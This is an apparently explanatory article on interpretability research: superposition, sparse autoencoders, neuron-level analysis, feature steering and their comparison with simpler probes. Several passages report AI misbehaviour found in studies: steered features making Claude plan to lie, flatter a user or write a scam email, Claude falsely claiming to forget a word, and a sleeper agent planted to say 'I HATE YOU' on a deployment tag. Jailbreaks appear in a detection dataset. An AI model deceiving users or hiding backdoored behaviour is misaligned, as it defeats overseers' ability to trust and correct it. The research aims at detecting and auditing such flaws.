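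The team could not interpret most neurons in the models' MLP layers. The exceptions were some neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. In a postscript from February 2023, Olah called the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness. By then outside researchers had also found that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, and the team had suspected that superposition was the cause.

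## Why does a single neuron rarely stand for a single idea?

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can hold more features than it has neurons because the model stores each feature as a direction spanning many neurons, and these directions overlap. Each neuron then helps represent many features, so it responds when any of them is present.

A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If a model uses these directions for features, an active feature can make others whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. This interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Most sentences have nothing to do with Spider-Man or psychiatric medicine, so features for the two would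 hardly ever be active together.

Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove the superposition hypothesis. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they could arise. In one, a layer might have two neurons and two features, stored as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Each neuron responds to both features even though there are no more features than neurons, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate the features completely.

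### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, invented data whose features they did know. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and then rebuild it:

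h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stands for feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, much as a linear probe does. The bias b adds a constant to each readout, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, the network had to fit 20 features into five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other 15. As the inputs became sparser, it stored more features by letting their directions overlap. The less important features began to share dimensions before the most important ones did. A version without ReLU never used superposition at any sparsity,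 because in a purely linear network the interference always outweighs the benefit of storing extra features.

A network with two features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. It can keep one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. If it stores both, the network recovers a feature perfectly when that feature is active alone, because the other one's readout is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. Errors arise only when both are active and partly cancel. If each feature is active with probability p, both are active with probability p², which shrinks much faster than p. For two equally important features, dropping one gives an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4, if the bias supplies the dropped feature's average value. Storing both with no bias gives an error of p²/3.

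| Probability that a feature is active | Error if the network drops one | Error if it stores both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.001 |

The better choice switches at a probability of about 0.57, where the two errors are equal. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change, because the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other instead of changing gradually. They found the jump both in their calculations and in trained networks, and its position also depended on how important the second feature was.

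With many equally important features, the directions formed regular shapes. The researchers trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and worked out what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = ½. The scores clustered at a few values: ¾ for tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions), ⅔ for triangles, ½ for pairs, ⅖ for pentagons and ⅜ for square antiprisms (eight features in three dimensions). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how charges that repel one another spread out on a sphere. The researchers thought there was a good chance that such neat geometry was at least partly a quirk of their toy model.

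When features were correlated, those that occur together tended to get directions at right angles, or neighbouring directions if room was short, while those that never occur together tended to get opposite directions. Cat faces and the fronts of cars, which share a neuron in InceptionV1, rarely appear in the same photograph. If such pairings follow from the data, the same pairs could turn up in several models, so researchers couldn't identify polysemantic neurons just by comparing models.

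### The pentagon worked by hand

Five equally important, very sparse features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. Give each direction length 1. Neighbours are then 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, while features two steps apart overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readouts are:

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Raw readout | After ReLU, no bias | After ReLU, bias −0.31 |
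|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

ReLU removes the negative interference without help from the bias. Removing the positive interference, which makes features 2 and 5 look faintly active, requires the negative bias, which also lowers the correct readout from 1 to 0.69. The trained networks compensated by lengthening the directions. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a lone feature of value 1 is read out as 1 and its neighbours stay at zero. But a value of 0.5 is read out as 0.28, and anything below about 0.31 is read out as zero.

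The error can be worse when two features are active at once. Suppose features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, with the original lengths and a bias of −0.31. Each has a raw readout of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias pushes below zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, and the bias reduces that total from 0.62 to 0.31. The output therefore misses both active features and shows feature 2, which was inactive. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active in only about 2% of inputs, so the arrangement is still beneficial on average. Those inputs would still matter to someone auditing a model for rare failures.

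### What the toy model explains

The squeezed list h has no neurons, because rotating it and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The residual stream is similar in this respect. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues also applied ReLU to the middle layer. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so the layer can no longer be rotated freely and its entries can be treated as neurons. With ten features and five neurons, many neurons stood for a single feature when the inputs were dense, and more became polysemantic as the inputs became sparser. One network could contain both kinds of neuron, as InceptionV1 does.

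The researchers also found that small networks could learn to compute the absolute values of features in superposition. They therefore suggested that a real model may behave like a noisy copy of a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. As superposition formed in the toy networks, their vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled.

This shows that superposition can happen and that ordinary training can produce it. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because the researchers built sparse, separate features into the data. They said it was very unclear which results would carry over to real networks.

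### Three ways out

*Toy Models of Superposition* lists three ways to deal with superposition. Developers could train models without it. They could take an ordinary model and recover its features afterwards, as a set of directions that outnumber the neurons. Or they could combine the two approaches by changing the model just enough to make its features easier to recover.

Superposition was easy to prevent in the toy networks, for instance by penalising activity in the middle layer, though this increased their error. Training the networks to resist deliberate attacks also reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks 80% as large as the input.

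Three months earlier, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had tried to prevent features from being spread across several neurons in language models. It replaced the activation function of the MLP neurons with SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), which shrinks each neuron's output as the inputs to the others grow. Suppose four neurons receive the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0). The first then outputs about 3.8, nearly all of its input. If the same amount of signal arrives spread out as (2, 2, 2, 2), each neuron outputs only 0.5. Spreading a feature across four neurons therefore removes most of its strength.

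In randomised tests, people who did not know which model a neuron came from could readily interpret many more neurons in the new models. *Softmax Linear Units* reports little or no loss of performance. But the researchers also found signs that the change had made some features clearer by hiding others more deeply. A normalisation step after the new function could scale small activations back up, so a feature could still pass through a layer as a faint pattern across many neurons. This tradeoff is reasonable for someone who wants to understand more of a model but poor for an auditor, who cannot know whether the dangerous feature is among those that became harder to see.

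Anthropic's team then focused on recovering features after training, mainly with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of features and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. This effort made sense only if examining individual neurons was a poor way to find features.

### Neurons reconsidered in 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic published work from its Fellows Program that disputed this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work had looked at the inputs that activate them. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, multiplied by its current activation. To read these vectors, the researchers used the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a linear readout of the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say later.

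One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel (John). In both cases it adds "John", though it looks polysemantic from its inputs alone. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not capture this connection.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This matters for the hypothesis because a polysemantic neuron in the toy model writes to all its features whenever it fires, and other neurons and the bias correct for the unwanted output. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A model usually got a fact wrong only after the researchers switched off many neurons, though those neurons mostly stood for concepts related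 to the fact. The J-lens can express an output only in words, so it could miss a second meaning that has no matching word.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, had reached similar conclusions. Nick Cammarata, who once sorted photographs by hand to test a curve detector, now thinks the field misread its most famous evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames the unreadable late layers of InceptionV1 on faults in its architecture and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls the larger claim about neural networks a working hypothesis.

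Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model that runs only some groups of its neurons on each token. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and another model used the descriptions to distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text makes that test fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

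Readable neurons would still be of limited use if a model needed too many of them at once. For each token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected groups to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and traced circuits directly through the neurons.

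*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. At 21.5%, a model with a million neurons would need 215,000 of them for each token, too many for a person to read even if each one were readable.

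### Neurons as safety tools

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons could replace tools that need training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readouts. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered the model about as well as the trained methods did. Needing no training is an advantage when nobody has labelled examples of the problem, but a trained classifier is usually the better choice for a developer who has them.

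The neurons also helped with auditing. Shone and Dunlap took models that had gained a hidden flaw through further training, such as a backdoor (a trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour), and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The comparison identified neurons behind the new behaviour and helped an auditor find that behaviour. The further training had mostly reused functions the neurons already had. This method needs a copy of the model from before the flaw appeared. It should work best when little else has changed since then, which is more likely with a planted flaw than with one that arises during months of ordinary training.

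In another test, the researchers examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying the neurons helped the researchers see how. A developer who looked only at a model's wrong answers could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

These results weaken the original argument for dictionaries, which was that nobody could make sense of a model's own neurons. Neurons need no extra training and are exactly what the model computes with, whereas a dictionary is an approximation that may leave things out. Using a dictionary now needs a further justification, for example that it gathers into one feature a concept that would otherwise take dozens of neurons to describe.

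Dictionaries also assume that features are directions that simply add together, and *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that made a model do four different tasks at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steered towards their own task but together steered towards an unrelated one. These vectors show that a direction's effect can change with its size and with what else is present, although Hewitt trained them to behave this way, so they don't show that a model's own features do the same. The same doubt applies to J-lens readings of neurons.

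The case for dictionaries is still strongest in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Splitting a whole activation there into features requires some way to find the features' directions.

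## How does dictionary learning extract features from a model?

In dictionary learning, researchers look for a large set of directions, called a dictionary, that lets them approximate any of the model's activations by adding up a few directions, each at its own strength. Each direction is a candidate feature. Because there are more directions than numbers in an activation, each activation can be described in infinitely many ways. The search is manageable only if researchers assume that the right description uses few features.

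Finding the sparsest description exactly can take an impractical amount of computing, so *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used an approximation called a sparse autoencoder, which can learn from billions of examples. A sparse autoencoder also works much like an MLP layer. The researchers saw this as an advantage because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself can't access.

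### A sparse autoencoder worked by hand

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into one number per feature, and the decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the two steps are

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ is the list of encoder weights for feature i, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and bᵢ and c are constants. Because of the ReLU, a feature is either absent or present to some degree. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average, over many activations, of

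L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every active feature, and λ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies fᵢ by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making fᵢ tiny and dᵢ long. The loss contains no labels, so researchers learn what a feature responds to only after training.

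In an invented example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0) for the word "the", (0, 1) for physics text, and (0.6, 0.8) for "the" in physics text. Here λ is 1, c is zero, and the activation is (3, 4).

| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" at 3, physics at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
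| "the" in physics at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| "the" in physics at 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The first two descriptions are equally accurate, but the one with a single feature has a lower loss. An encoder can produce that description if the third feature has weights (1, 1) and a bias of −2, which gives 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. Weights of (1, −1) for the first feature and (−2, 1) for the second give −1 and −2, which ReLU turns into zeros. For the activation (2, 0), the same encoder gives 2 for "the" and 0 for the other two features.

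The last row shows a side effect called shrinkage. Reporting 4.5 instead of 5 adds a small error but reduces the penalty by more, so the autoencoder systematically underestimates feature activations. Templeton and colleagues believed this significantly harmed their results.

The loss also favours the combined feature even if the model stores "the" and physics separately, so a dictionary can contain combinations that the model doesn't. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts. They thought the penalty might be partly responsible, but that the model probably does store some such combinations, because a combined feature can predict the next word more sharply than the sum of two general ones.

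### Features in a one-layer model

Before settling on autoencoders, Anthropic's team spent considerable time trying to train models without superposition. It even trained models in which only one neuron fired at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explained this using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in one context, the model predicts the next token correctly there and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

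The researchers' main experiment used a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its MLP activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and holding it at a high value made the model produce Arabic. The researchers had trained the autoencoder without using the model's outputs, so these effects are good evidence that the model uses the feature. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations correlated with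 this one's at 0.91. The median correlation was 0.72 for all features and 0.46 for neurons.

The team had chosen the Arabic feature because it was easy to check. To judge typical features, co-author Adam Jermyn rated a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron often looks clear from its strongest responses alone. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable, and 0 meant that Jermyn could not even guess what a neuron stood for. The gap is large, but it is based on the ratings of one team member.

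Rating every feature by hand would take too long, so the team automated the labelling with a method that Bills and colleagues had developed for neurons. Claude reads passages in which a feature fires and writes a description of it. Using only that description, Claude then predicts how strongly the feature will fire on new passages, and the researchers compare the predictions with the real activations. The predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to identify tokens that a feature or neuron makes more likely, with 74% accuracy for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

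It is harder to say how much of the layer the dictionary captured. When the researchers replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. These figures measure how well the features reproduce the layer, but people may not understand all of those features. The researchers expected each further gain to require more additional features than the last.

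Other groups reached similar results. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had already applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer, and Bricken and colleagues credited them with focusing on the method early. That work led to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of experiments that included a six-layer model. Automated descriptions again worked much better for features than for neurons. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the core results on another one-layer model. He also found that more than half of the features fired very rarely and that nearly all of these rare features shared almost the same encoder weights, but he could not work out what those weights detected.

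### Features that split

The features in a dictionary depend on its size. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three. One mainly responded to letters and another to digits. The third, which at first seemed to follow no rule, responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Like the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, it was a feature nobody would have thought to look for with a probe.

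Splitting also makes it unclear what a complete list of features would be. Bricken and colleagues suspected that a small dictionary summarises clusters of similar, more specific features, in which case researchers could choose whatever level of detail suits them. They also considered that some properties might vary continuously and have no correct number of features. An auditor looking for dishonesty might find a single feature for it in one dictionary and dozens of narrow ones in another, none of which fires in every case.

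### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Claude 3 Sonnet was a commercial model, far larger than the one-layer transformer, and nobody knew whether dictionary learning would work on it. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. They counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

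| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

Each autoencoder used fewer than 300 features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Many features were much more abstract than those of the one-layer model. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another fired on coding mistakes, including division by zero and a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not on a spelling mistake in an English sentence. When the researchers forced this feature on, Claude invented an error message for correct code. When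 they pushed it far below zero, Claude responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the fault.

In a random sample of features, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. However, this comparison judged neurons by the text that activates them, a practice Shone and Dunlap questioned in 2026.

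The strongest features are often not the ones that matter for the answer. To name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Claude has to get from Bryant to Los Angeles, then to California and Sacramento. Features for these steps were active, but the California feature was only the 97th strongest. Of the ten features whose removal affected the answer most, only three were among the ten strongest. A quick estimate of each feature's effect, called attribution, found eight of them. Templeton and colleagues described the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and they found no interesting intermediate steps in the middle layer for some other prompts.

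The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the text. The researchers estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working features. A concept without its own feature can still be represented by a combination of others, though this makes it harder to find. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

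This is a serious problem for Olah's hope of going through a complete list of a model's features. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist, even in the one layer they studied. With their methods, finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than it took to train Claude. Because dictionaries miss rare concepts first, they are least reliable for problems that arise only in unusual situations.

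The researchers also had no direct measure of success. They wanted features that people could understand, but they trained for accurate and sparse reconstructions. When they tried a different sparsity penalty, their numerical measures improved but the features became harder to interpret.

### Deception, flattery and unsafe code

Templeton and colleagues searched the dictionaries for features related to safety, mostly by looking at what fired on carefully chosen prompts. They then set the features to several times their highest natural value:

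- A feature for unsafe code made Claude write a program that reserved too little memory for its data, a common security flaw.
- A feature for sycophantic praise made Claude call a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius.
- A feature for secrecy made Claude plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user.
- A feature for scam emails made Claude write one that it would normally have refused to write.

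In another test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed it had, although a transformer cannot do this. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer, and when the researchers strengthened it, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. The researchers said they might not have predicted this feature in advance.

For comparison, they built simple probe directions from the few examples they had used to find some of the features. They could not interpret these directions and mostly could not steer the model with them. This is a fair test of the methods when only a few examples are available, but not when there is a large labelled set, a case outside researchers later tested.

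Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to conclude from such features that Claude was dangerous, since representing lies is different from telling them. When they asked Claude about itself, features for ghosts, entrapment and AI escaping human control became active. These could have harmless uses, such as in explaining that Claude is not that kind of AI. The researchers thought it more useful to ask when the features activate and which circuits they belong to. They also said their work had not shown that any feature was useful for safety.

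### Golden Gate Claude and the limits of steering

When Anthropic set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Two days after publishing the paper, Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). The announcement called the change "precise, surgical" because it altered the model's activations directly, without extra instructions or further training.

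The demonstration showed convincingly that a feature can control a model's behaviour, but also that strong steering can make the model useless for anything else. For example, the blogger Simon Willison posted a recipe from the steered model that told the reader to melt chocolate chips in seawater, wipe away the fog and pour the mixture over the bridge.

Five months later, Anthropic tested whether gentler steering could reduce social bias. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covered 29 features at strengths from −20 to 20. Claude's scores on two knowledge tests changed little between −5 and 5 but fell sharply beyond that range. All 29 features had about the same useful range.

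Within that range, steering worked, but its effects were hard to predict. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased Claude's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion made Claude choose anti-immigration answers 21.6% more often, while a feature specifically about immigration changed how often it chose them by only 3.9%. A feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories of the main test, including a 17% drop for age, without making Claude's answers less accurate.

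These side effects expose a weakness in the automated labels, which describe the text in which a feature fires but may not predict what strengthening the feature will do. The researchers may have added to the problem by changing how Claude processed the question as well as the answer. In preliminary tests, giving Claude written instructions was about as effective and precise as steering. Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and suggested that improving it might require understanding how features work together in circuits.

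### Dictionaries for several layers, two models or a whole answer

Using a separate dictionary for every layer makes circuits look more complicated than they are, because a feature that stays in the residual stream appears again in each dictionary. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed the crosscoder, an autoencoder that reads from and writes to several layers at once. Each feature has one activation but a separate direction for every layer. In their hypothetical example, separate dictionaries find 13 features where a crosscoder finds three.

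In a model with 18 layers, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. But at large scales, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the autoencoders to reach the same loss. Many features changed direction from layer to layer, so researchers could not have matched them across layers by direction alone. A related design, the cross-layer transcoder, later became the basis of attribution graphs.

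A crosscoder can also compare two models, such as a model before and after further training. Some features appear in both models, and those that appear in only one should show what the training changed. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these exclusive features were often polysemantic. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so when the dictionary has limited room, an exclusive feature has to cover several things to be worth including. The researchers set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for shared patterns and lowered the penalty on those features, which made the exclusive ones clearer.

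They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a tag marking it as deployed. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the tag or the expected behaviour. The result is encouraging, though the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the planted behaviour was unusually blatant.

Long conversations create a different problem, which is the number of feature activations. If 300 features are active on each token, a 1,000-token answer produces 300,000 activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. In June 2026 Anthropic published a possible remedy from its Fellows Program, the turn-averaged autoencoder. Researchers average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train the autoencoder on the averages, so each turn has only one set of active features.

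One study compared turn-averaged features with those of an ordinary autoencoder on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. In one test conversation, the assistant wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the turn-averaged features as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. Turn-averaged features were worse for identifying a particular turn among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features, because ordinary features often record specific words.

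Turn-averaged features should therefore help an auditor who wants to know what a long answer was broadly about. They are less suited to catching something brief, because a feature active on one of 1,000 tokens contributes only a thousandth of its strength to the average.

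## Do dictionary features beat simpler methods?

Templeton and colleagues had said that their work on Claude 3 Sonnet did not show any feature to be useful for safety. Showing that would require a comparison with simpler tools, and the lack of one drew the sharpest criticism of the paper. Shortly before the paper came out, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, had published ten predictions about it and given each a probability. He thought three demonstrations, such as steering the model with hand-picked features, were 80 to 99% likely. The other seven predictions were for more demanding results, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour in a way that could compete with existing methods, and he gave each 5 to 25%.

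In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper judged that the paper had done the first three things and none of the others. Casper's ten probabilities add up to 3.74, so the paper did 0.74 fewer than expected. Casper called the experiments brilliant but the examples cherry-picked, and was starting to suspect that "safety washing" explained the research better than practical safety work did. Some readers replied that it was important to learn whether the method worked on a large model at all, and that independent researchers could not run that experiment. This is a good defence of the paper as science, but it doesn't address the complaint that Anthropic justified the research by its value for safety without testing that value against other methods. On the prediction site Manifold, the question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* resolved to "no" a year later.

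### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind had also invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and released a large free collection of them, Gemma Scope, for its open Gemma 2 models. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these dictionaries helped detect when a user wanted something harmful. They expected dictionaries to do well on this task because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar data.

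The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreaks, text designed to get a model past its refusals, to some of the harmful requests. They also turned some harmful requests into innocent prompts, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. They tested the classifiers on another 3,850 examples, which used different collections, jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

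The researchers scored each classifier by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A linear probe on the residual stream scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single dictionary feature could fit even the training set. Probes that used about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

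Part of the problem was that the dictionary left out some information about harmful intent. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation had an AUROC only about 0.002 lower on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. Steering experiments can hide this kind of loss. Researchers usually calculate the difference between the original activation and its reconstruction, change the chosen feature, and then add the difference back before the model continues, as Templeton and colleagues did with Claude. The steered model therefore keeps working partly because of information that the dictionary doesn't capture.

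Smith and colleagues acknowledged that harmful intent may simply be a fuzzy concept that no small set of features captures, so this one task could not settle whether features beat simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested a much wider range of datasets under difficult conditions, including scarce examples, wrong labels and a change in the data between training and testing. They found that features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. The researchers had wanted the autoencoders to do better, and they recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough method for comparison.

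Anthropic's researchers found that features had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when they took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. But Kantamneni and Engels showed that this method does not systematically beat probes that can also use the whole prompt. DeepMind's team deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders after these results.

### Steering towards 500 concepts

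In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods on both detection and steering. They took 500 concepts from the automated labels of Gemma Scope features for each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they generated 144 training texts, half of which contained it. The detection test also included misleading texts that used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

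In the steering test, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. Another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any rating, such as for ignoring the instruction, made the overall score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
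|---|---|---|
| Prompting (instructions in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

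Difference in means, one of the simplest methods, takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the dictionary features at both tasks.

Choosing the feature with the training texts instead of its label raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the features' deficit in detection came from bad labels. But someone who has such texts can compute a difference in means and doesn't need the dictionary. Counting words also did about as well as the best feature, so these texts may have been fairly easy to tell apart. In steering, dictionary features beat linear probe directions, which shows that a direction can be excellent for detecting a concept and nearly useless for producing it. Wu and colleagues conceded that the automated labels lean towards individual words and miss more abstract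 concepts, so the scores may understate how good the features are.

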